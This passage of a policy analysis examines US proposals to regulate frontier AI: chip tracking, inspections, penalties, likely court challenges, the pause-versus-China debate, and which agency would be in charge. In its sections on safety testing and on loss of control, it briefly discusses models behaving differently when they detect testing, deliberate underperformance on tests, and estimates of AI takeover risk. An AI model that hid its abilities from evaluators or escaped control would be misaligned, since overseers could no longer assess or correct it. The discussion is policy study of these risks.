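In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. On November 30 Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia gave no start date, but the announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible.

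Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit whatever the bill adds to the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, replies that the bill forbids back doors and kill switches. The passage it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch, so a company could still add one.

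The most careful assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET favors using timed signals to track chips, with physical inspections to follow up on leads and a trusted third party running the system. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET thinks the checks would help investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. A failed check is therefore better treated as a reason to send an inspector than as proof of a crime.

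The inspections could be weak too. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that on-site audits need only be "periodic" in the version the House committee approved in March. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. That version also gives the department up to a year to impose its requirements, up from 180 days in the bill as introduced.

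#### Where the bill stands

The bill had not become law by December 4, 2026, but it was closer than any of the frontier AI bills. Congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) called this his first sign of support.

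The final text was not yet public, and its details could still differ from the committee's version. A June amendment from Huizenga (2026), the bill's House sponsor, would have begun with a study of possible tracking methods. A law about exported chips won't cover those that stay in the United States, where most American frontier models are trained. But the same chips are sold domestically, so a later Congress could probably extend the checks to them without Nvidia having to develop new technology.

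### Electricity, inspections and insiders

Large data centers are easy to find because they use so much power. With cooling and networking, an H100-class chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. Utilities meter that electricity, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. The 20-megawatt threshold in the Sanders data center bill is enough to power about 14,000 such chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 200 days.

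Power data can't reliably show what a data center's chips are doing. Training often makes thousands of chips compute and pause at the same time, which can cause recognizable swings in demand, but batteries or other computing tasks can smooth these out. An official who relied on electricity data alone would often mistake the operation of a popular chatbot for a secret training run.

An on-site inspector could learn more by checking the company's records against its equipment. Suppose a site has 50,000 chips, and its reported projects account for 30,000 of them over three months. The company should be able to show from its logs what the other 20,000 did. This check works only if the logs are hard to alter and the inspector sees every site. A company could still divide a run among several data centers, though slow connections between them would make training less efficient.

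The government would usually need a warrant to inspect a data center if the company refused entry. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant, but can get one under a neutral inspection plan without evidence of a particular violation. The Court allows warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but in 2015 it refused to include hotels. Congress would therefore be unwise to assume that data centers qualify for this exception.

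Researchers have worked out stricter methods for verifying treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. These layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and much of the technology doesn't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes an even more determined opponent, a government that may spend billions of dollars to evade the rules. A regulator dealing with an American company has an easier job because it can subpoena documents and question employees under oath, and the company's investors would also object to a secret billion-dollar project.

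Employees can report what monitoring equipment can't detect, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning. California protects some AI workers who report catastrophic risks. The U.S. Senate unanimously passed a bill in May that would encourage people to report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. A similar program for AI safety would probably cost much less than tracking every chip. The coalition behind the September letter cited whistleblowers' accounts as a reason to act but did not include whistleblower protection in its minimum demands.

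### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published model legislation that combined many of these methods. A new agency would track high-performance AI hardware and require permits for the most worrying systems. The group hoped that a member of Congress would adopt the text. Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in his blog post *RTFB*.

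Monitoring would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual compute threshold. The 30,000-chip cluster that needs 96 days for a frontier run could reach that level in 23 hours. Before training such a model, a developer would have to register who was training it, where, why, and the maximum computing power to be used. The developer would then have to test the model every month, and stop and report it if the model scored 80 percent on any of several benchmarks.

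Above that level, the developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's parameters, and release. Panels of three officials would decide within 60 days. They would score each application partly on the applicant's reputation, and Mowshowitz worried that an administration could use this criterion to refuse companies it disliked.

Advance registration is the most useful part for monitoring. Officials could compare the plans with the tracked hardware and look into any large cluster without a plan. But the bill's penalties would have undermined this by giving a company that expected a refusal a reason not to apply. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit would have been a felony, while using or improving one without ever applying would have been only a misdemeanor.

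### What safety tests can miss

Enforcing a law that depends on what a model can do requires testing the model as well as knowing about its training run. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or given the model the right tools. Someone else may find them after release. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

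Rare behavior is a problem even for honest and competent testers. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 attempts. The chance that 1,000 test runs reveal this is:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

If users then give the model a million similar tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

Developers might also make their models do badly on tests on purpose. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have made it a misdemeanor to sabotage a benchmark score to avoid regulation, and Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony. Either way, prosecutors would have to show that the company had held the model back deliberately, which is difficult if a poorly designed test could also explain the low score. A law that relies on tests should at least let officials reopen a case when new evidence appears, and passing a test shouldn't protect a company that later ignores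 signs of danger.

### How much each penalty deters

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum fine is $1 million a day for each violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day, the fine for one violation would be about 0.7 percent of daily revenue.

| Maximum fine | Amount for this company | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $1 million a day | 10.5 minutes of each day |
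| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | 1 hour 45 minutes of each day |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of annual revenue, or $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The company's gain from breaking the rule matters more than the fine's share of its revenue. If an early release adds $15 million a day in profit, a fine of $1 million a day is a minor expense. If the company also thinks it has an even chance of escaping detection, the fine would have to exceed $30 million a day to make the violation unprofitable. Courts might count one release as several violations, which would raise the total, but the company's lawyers would contest the count.

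A fine of $1 million a day may be enough to deter late reports, because reports cost little to file, but it is too small for a rule that delays a valuable product. Congress could tie fines for breaking such a rule to revenue or to the profit from the violation, as the EU partly does.

A court order can be much stronger. If a company defies an order to stop using a model, the judge can hold it in contempt, raise the fines until it complies, and jail the executives responsible. But the government has to persuade the judge first, which takes time. An emergency order from an agency is faster, which matters if a model is already attacking other computers, but officials are more likely to make a mistake when they act before anyone has tested their evidence.

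Prison terms are harder than fines to treat as a business expense, because managers have to serve them personally. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of 10 years for willfully defying an emergency order. The summary of the superintelligence ban lists 20 years, which Sanders and Casar say is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy proposed 10 to 25 years for the felonies in its proposal. Longer sentences may add little, because criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Money for inspectors could therefore do more good than adding ten years to the sentences.

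The heaviest penalty for a company is losing the right to operate. Sanders and Casar call theirs a "corporate death penalty" but don't define it in their summary. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, shows how final such a penalty can be. After a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, the firm had to stop auditing public companies, and it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save it. Officials might hesitate to impose such a penalty on a company whose models hospitals and the military use every day, and a developer that expected this would have less to fear. Suspending the right to train new models, but letting the company keep running its existing ones, would be a more believable threat.

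### Likely court challenges

Developers would almost certainly sue over a strict law. Their chances of winning would depend a good deal on the law's wording, and courts have decided few cases about AI itself.

#### Free speech

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means the government bans speech before it is made, which American courts very rarely allow. The objection is strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's parameters.

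The precedents come mainly from older disputes about software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that the government couldn't require a license to export it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

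A law aimed at a model's ability to break into computers would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge under *Corley*. A model's parameters also have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because programmers can exchange ideas by reading code, but nobody can read a trillion parameters. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but that was one trial judge's preliminary view and carries little weight as precedent.

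If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing law would need clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A permit that depended on the applicant's reputation or the political opinions in a model's output would be legally vulnerable.

Reporting duties are safer from First Amendment challenges, but courts can still strike them down. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and disinformation. Congress could avoid most of this risk by asking for facts about computing power, security and accidents.

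#### Due process

The government must normally give a company notice and a hearing before taking away something valuable, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterward. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which upheld a law that let inspectors immediately stop dangerous mining operations, because the owners could get a prompt review. The FRONTIER Act's temporary orders, with their quick hearings, follow much the same pattern.

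The Center for AI Policy's bill would have given companies several chances to appeal a refusal to approve a model. Mowshowitz disliked this because he thought approving a dangerous model would be a worse mistake than rejecting a safe one. But the appeals would also have helped the law survive in court. Congress can reduce the risk by keeping a model off the market while an appeal is under way.

It is unclear whether an agency could impose fines for breaking AI safety rules without a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose fines for fraud in its own tribunal, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The ruling left in place a 1977 decision that allowed in-house fines for workplace safety violations, and AI safety rules arguably resemble workplace safety rules more than fraud laws. Congress could avoid the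 issue by having the Justice Department seek large fines in an ordinary court, though this would be somewhat slower.

#### Vagueness

A criminal law has to give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury". A defendant could compare that provision with the Sanders-Casar ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, since both require a court to estimate a danger that has not occurred.

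The comparison is inexact because the sentencing law made judges imagine a typical version of a crime, while a court applying the AI ban would examine a real model. The justices said that laws about the risk of actual conduct are usually acceptable. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, which can ask a regulator for advice. Vagueness is therefore a much greater threat to the ban's prison terms than to an audit requirement with the same definitions.

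#### Delegation to agencies

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court kept this lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), so a law directing the Commerce Department to prevent defined catastrophic risks would probably meet it.

Agencies have more trouble in court when they claim a large power that Congress didn't clearly give them. The Supreme Court rejected a broad climate rule on that ground in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), and in *Loper Bright* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. In February 2026 it ruled that a 1977 emergency-powers law didn't authorize Trump's tariffs. These decisions would make it risky to revive Biden's reporting rule under the Defense Production Act, and riskier still to use the Act to impose a pause. A new statute that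 expressly mentioned training runs, permits and shutdowns would be much easier to defend.

Developers might benefit from a lawsuit even if they eventually lost. If a judge suspended a rule for 18 months during the case, a company could train and release several models in that time. Congress could write the most urgent duties, such as reporting incidents and giving notice of large training runs, into the statute. Those duties would then stay in force even if a challenge to an agency's rules succeeded.

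## Whether a US slowdown would buy safety or cost the lead over China

A US law would bind only developers within reach of American courts, so Chinese companies could keep training larger models while their American rivals waited. Many opponents of a pause consider that reason enough to reject one.

### The argument step by step

1. China would keep developing AI if American companies stopped.
2. The US lead is only months long.
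3. A pause long enough to make AI safer would therefore use up most of the lead, or all of it.
4. Falling behind China would be worse than the risk that the pause avoided.

There is some evidence for step 1. In September, Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while expressing concern about the risks. Step 4 is a judgment about governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not "build AI first". His company, Anthropic, has argued that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms for everyone else. A government with better AI could also use it for surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons.

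The risk of losing the lead to China is a weak objection to the milder bills. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold US advantage in computing power. A pause would reduce the US lead far more.

As an illustration, suppose the US is eight months ahead and Congress imposes a six-month pause. Two months of the lead remain if China keeps going at full speed, and five remain if it moves at half speed:

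lead left = lead − (length of pause × China's speed)

| US pause | China at full speed | China at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 months left | 6.5 months left |
| 6 months | 2 months left | 5 months left |
| 12 months | China 4 months ahead | 2 months left |

A year's pause in the US could give China the lead, depending largely on how long the US lead is and how fast China could advance without new American models to learn from.

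### How long the lead is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and found a gap of about eight months.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said it was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, cites a joint US-UK government assessment that put the model closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. He thinks China is six to eight months behind overall. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the lead at four to eight months. These estimates agree fairly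 well, though they use different methods.

Some reports give the gap as a difference in performance, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a difference of 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work. If the best score on a test rises from 90 to 93 in eight months, a model eight months behind trails by only three points.

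Most of these figures compare models that the public can use. The true US lead may be longer, because American companies have unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the trouble at Hugging Face. Chinese companies may have some too.

### How fast China could move alone

A US pause would affect some sources of Chinese progress much more than others. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish capabilities that China develops with its own chips, researchers and data from those it gets from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation.

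Distillation is probably the easiest of these for American companies to restrict. McGuire describes Chinese developers querying a US model hundreds of thousands or millions of times to generate training data. He notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, which suggests that it was trained on Claude's answers, although the name could also have come from internet text in its training data.

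Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that show increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. A US official said Washington considers this practice, known as distillation, the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

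If the official is right, a US pause would slow China considerably. Chinese companies could keep learning from American models already on the market, but those models would stop improving. Distillation can bring the companies close to the level of those models, but they would need original research to get well past it.

The AI Futures Project expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. For a lead of four to eight months, that implies that China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of its present speed:

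4 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.33 and 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.67

The half speed used in the table is therefore a reasonable middle case. But the estimate comes from a group that wants a slowdown, and China might close the gap faster at first, while it still had a lot to copy.

#### The advantage in chips

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US as a whole has about nine times China's AI computing power, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack considers this multiyear lead in chips more important than a few months' lead in research.

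More chips speed up research, but less than proportionally, partly because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5. The American laboratory could match its Chinese rival's research effort with 29 percent of its chips (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety work, security and customers. With 57 percent, it would have twice the rival's research computing power and, by the square-root rule, work about 1.4 times as fast.

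This is a good argument for slowing down but a weaker one for stopping, because chips can't speed up research that the law forbids, though they would help once it resumed. If the US had fallen four months behind and then worked at 1.9 times China's speed, it would gain 0.9 months each month and catch up in about four and a half months. That estimate is optimistic, since the country with better AI systems would also have better AI researchers.

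There are other reasons for caution. If American laboratories already work nearly twice as fast, their lead should be growing, but McGuire says only that China "is not falling further behind". Distillation and copied methods may explain the difference, and China could still use them after a pause. China could also combine its chips in one national project. If the US had nine units of computing power to China's one, and five American developers shared the nine equally, each would have 1.8 units.

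#### Models that anyone can download

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a US pause wouldn't keep their abilities away from anyone else. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. In cyber capabilities the gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as measured in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

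McGuire worries about what happens when an open-weight model can hack as well as Claude Mythos 5, because users can easily remove its safeguards. A six-month US pause would probably not prevent this, since Chinese developers could build such a model on their own. The pause could delay more capable systems that nobody has built yet. People who mainly fear hackers and terrorists therefore have less to gain from a US pause than people who fear losing control of superintelligence.

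### Slowing China with export controls

Some people who want a slower pace would try to slow China as well. Amodei wants the US to pursue coordination with China without loosening export controls. McGuire argues that distillation replaces only part of the work of training a model, so the best response is to deny Chinese companies the American computing power they need to do the rest and to serve customers. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

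The controls appear to be working to some extent. Days after the Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect in November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release brings the same improvement, Moonshot's models would then improve at half the usual rate or less. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has delayed its next flagship model because of the rule and because OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

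Congressional leaders want to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill. Faisal reported that Congress is also moving toward a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, to China. A sales ban would add little if Chinese companies could still smuggle the chips or rent them in Thailand, so its effect depends on the location checks and the remote-access rule.

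Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on behalf of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, but the delays at Moonshot and Z.AI are independent evidence for the claim. But export controls can't take back the chips China already has, and they give it a stronger reason to make its own.

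### Stopping only if others do

According to the Astral Codex Ten post, most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. Even Pause AI, an activist group with some of the most far-reaching demands, mainly asks for an international treaty that China would also sign. A mutual pause removes step 1 of the opponents' argument, but someone still has to act first.

Anthropic argues that a large US lead would make China more willing to discuss safety. Lifland thinks the US should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Little direct evidence supports either theory of how China would respond.

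Lifland's plan also depends on how long the talks take. The first US-Soviet agreement to limit strategic weapons took about two and a half years to negotiate, longer than the year China would supposedly need to catch up. The US would probably have to resume development before it reached a comparable treaty, but a simpler interim agreement might come sooner.

Congress could make a pause depend on the size of the US lead, for example by ending it if CAISI found the best Chinese model was within three months of the best American one. Officials would need to keep testing Chinese models, and they might not learn about an unreleased one in time. American companies would need to be ready to restart quickly, so the law would have to let them keep their staff and maintain their equipment.

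#### What an agreement might contain

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Much of the proposal concerns verification, since neither government would trust the other.

An agreement would also have to account for countries that are behind. *AI breakout time*, a proposal written shortly before Trump and Xi met in September, says governments could freeze each company at its current level or let the others catch up with the leader and then stop. The second option would give China more reason to accept a deal, but it would also give members of Congress who consider the US lead essential more reason to reject it.

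The two governments already have some contact. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and IFP, a think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapidly improving AI and prepare ways to verify them. But trust is low. A Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's idea for a pause acknowledges that both countries would have to take part, but treats the idea as part of a company strategy that also includes defense work.

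The AI Futures Project estimates that a domestic slowdown could gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. If safety takes as long as Lifland expects, international coordination will likely be necessary. A US pause alone would then be useful mainly if it led to such an agreement or if the US used the year exceptionally well.

### If nobody can control it

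Supporters of a pause also dispute step 4. An AI system that escapes human control endangers Americans and Chinese alike, whichever country built it, so winning a race to build one would be no advantage. China's leaders also have good reason to fear a system they can't control, so they might slow down out of self-interest.

That is a strong reply for someone who thinks loss of control is likely. In an example from the AI Futures Project, racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of permanent AI takeover, and careful regulation lowers it to about 40 percent while the US stays ahead of China. The group chose the numbers to illustrate its method, and most people would consider them very high.

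With lower numbers the choice is harder. Suppose that a US pause reduces the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 8 percent but raises the chance of China taking the lead from 10 to 25 percent. The pause is then worthwhile only if losing control would be at least 7.5 times as bad as a Chinese lead:

(25 − 10) ÷ (10 − 8) = 7.5

Someone who expects human extinction would easily accept that ratio, while someone who expects a serious but recoverable accident would not. Opponents can also argue that the risk would hardly fall, because Chinese developers could lose control of their own systems during a US slowdown.

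The US lead may also be less secure than it seems. Parrack notes that China could erase much or all of it overnight by stealing an American model's parameters, and that frontier laboratories aren't on track to protect themselves against a foreign government. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, they might end up with a larger lead over China in the systems that matter most. They would have to do this deliberately, because pausing training doesn't by itself make data centers more secure.

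### What a delay gains

Pausing one activity can delay dangerous AI by much less time than the pause lasts. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median delay from Anthropic's six-week wait is two to three days, or one day of delay for every 14 to 21 days of waiting.

The model assumes that the company's other research continues during those six weeks. An AI system that starts training in January can use whatever the company learned in December, so the company recovers much of the lost time. Lifland and his colleagues think the model slightly underestimates the delay. The figure is a median, so the delay could be shorter or longer.

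An industry-wide halt could do more than a pause by one company, because rivals couldn't press ahead in the meantime. It would do much more if it covered research as well as large training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power this way, so a 15 percent cap would cut that work by more than three-quarters.

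| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week wait before one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15 percent cap from January 2027 | An "intelligence explosion", the very fast progress that might follow such automation | About a year |

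Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project produced all of these estimates. Their figures for the two waiting periods assume that companies keep applying the rule as AI research speeds up. They acknowledge that restricting the use of new models would matter less if AI did not speed up research much. The ranking of the measures is therefore easier to trust than the exact numbers.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), from the same group, say they would welcome limits on pretraining but prefer other methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on such limits until they can monitor AI better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies could game the measure, and as Pachocki noted, models can also improve through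 work outside pretraining.

The benefit of a slowdown also depends on what people do with the extra time. One option from the AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 25 percent of their computing power for safety research and publish nearly all of the results. Publication would discourage companies from disguising product research as safety work, because competitors could use the results too.

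A pause may also come too early. The US can use up its lead only once, and the AI Futures Project expects a month of pause to be more valuable once AI systems can help with safety research. Its members agree that development should slow sharply at about the point where AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether to slow it sharply sooner. Waiting is also risky, because officials might not recognize that point until developers had passed it.

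### The jump after a pause

Critics of a pause argue that it would only delay progress, because companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. When the pause ended, developers could combine the added chips and methods to train a model far more capable than the last one.

If each year the computing power available for training triples and better methods halve the amount needed for a given ability, the first new model after a one-year pause could have the equivalent of six times as much computing power as its predecessor. After a two-year pause, it could have 36 times as much. Without a pause, developers would reach the same level through several smaller steps and could study each model before building the next.

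The additional danger comes from the size of the step between the last model before the pause and the first one after it, because safeguards that worked on the old model might fail on the new one. The new model wouldn't be more advanced than the one developers would otherwise have had by that date.

A broader pause would reduce the jump. The data center moratorium that Sanders proposed would limit the supply of chips, and MIRI's agreement would restrict research into new methods. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, though they would still need many to serve customers and could later use those chips for training. Research would be harder to restrict, because a few people can develop an idea without much equipment.

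Regulators could also end the pause gradually. If they let the effective computing power of new models double every three months, and tested the models at each step, they would spread a sixfold jump over nearly eight months. Companies would probably complain that this prolonged the pause, and the pressure to skip steps would be greatest if China had almost caught up.

The AI Futures Project is most concerned about the problem under international agreements, which could last long enough to leave many chips unavailable for AI research. If such an agreement collapsed, every country could start using those chips at once. The group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this danger.

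The fear that AI capabilities would jump when a pause ended partly conflicts with the fear of losing to China. A jump would let American companies quickly regain much of the lead they had lost. Without one, the lead would be harder to regain, but ending the pause would be less dangerous. An opponent of a pause can still hold both views by arguing that the jump would come during a close race, when companies would have the least time to check what they had built.

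## Which agencies, committees and states would be in charge

Most of the proposals would have a federal official decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or when a pause can end, but they assign these decisions to different agencies. Several committees claim the right to write the law, and three states have already passed their own laws.

### Four candidates for the job

The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would rely on the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI models. Sanders and Casar want a new cabinet department.

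| Candidate | Expertise | Secrecy | Budget | Conflicting missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Tests frontier models and runs export controls | Has fewer secure facilities than Energy | $100 million a year for CAISI in the June draft, no set amount in the July bill | Promotes American business |
| Energy | Nuclear weapons scientists and supercomputers | Decades of classified research | Large, but committed to other work | Develops AI for science |
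| Homeland Security | Cyber defense and emergencies | Handles classified warnings | Large, but mostly for borders and disasters | Uses AI in its own enforcement work |
| New department | Would have to hire or borrow it | Would have to build secure facilities | Needs new money from Congress | None at first |

The Commerce Department could start soonest, because CAISI already tests models. But CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which doesn't regulate anyone. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that the June draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and let it write binding rules. Companies might be less open with testers who could also punish them.

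The $100 million in the June draft would pay for about 200 people at $500,000 each per year, including computing and office space. The government would need roughly that many testers to examine every significant internal version from five developers.

Another concern is that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has, according to Bullock, generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. Bullock still sees value in passing a law now, because an agency can't acquire technical expertise in a few months and a more interested administration could use the powers later.

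The Department of Energy has the strongest case for running the most secret tests. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires people who know how to design one, and much of that knowledge is classified. The department's laboratories employ such people and already have secure buildings for them. The laboratories have less of an advantage in judging whether an AI agent might escape from a company's network.

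Homeland Security's cyber agency works with utilities and hospitals, so it might hear of an attack early. That makes the department a reasonable choice to issue emergency orders, though it is a weaker choice to judge a model before release. The agency also lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

According to Bullock, the White House has instead relied on the National Security Agency (NSA) to lead its voluntary reviews, which test what frontier models can do in a cyberattack. The NSA has excellent hackers, but it also exploits software flaws to spy on other countries, so it has a reason to keep secret some of the flaws found with a model. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether the NSA treated all companies alike.

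A new department would avoid these conflicts but would take the most time to set up. Congress formed most of the Department of Homeland Security by moving in 22 existing agencies, and it could do the same on a smaller scale by transferring CAISI to an AI department. A quicker option is to have Energy and the NSA run the classified tests and let Commerce make the decisions, though Congress would have to specify in the law what happens when the agencies disagree.

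### Lessons from nuclear power, aviation and banking

Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants to regulate frontier models the way the government regulates nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to bank examiners. Regulators of nuclear weapons, aviation and banking have all made mistakes that Congress could avoid when regulating AI.

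The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the safety work, and the promotional work eventually went to the Energy Department. Congress would risk repeating the mistake if it gave AI safety to an office that is also supposed to help American AI companies grow. The Commerce and Energy departments both have this conflict, although a separate safety office inside either one would reduce it.

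Aviation shows the danger of relying on a manufacturer's employees. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and the agency's own engineers did not fully understand a change to the plane's flight-control software. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An AI agency could likewise leave most tests to private verification organizations, but it would need enough experts to repeat the important ones.

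Banking before the 2008 financial crisis shows why companies shouldn't be able to choose their regulator. A lender could change its federal supervisor by changing its charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the institutions it supervised, including Washington Mutual, which paid as much as 15 percent of the office's budget. Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office.

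Fees would be even riskier in AI. If five frontier developers paid equal shares of an agency's budget, each would provide 20 percent of it. Congress could make the fees compulsory and give companies no other agency to choose, so that none could threaten to take its money elsewhere. If Congress funded the agency instead, the agency would not depend on the companies for money, but lawmakers who disliked it could cut its budget.

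### The president's power to fire the regulator

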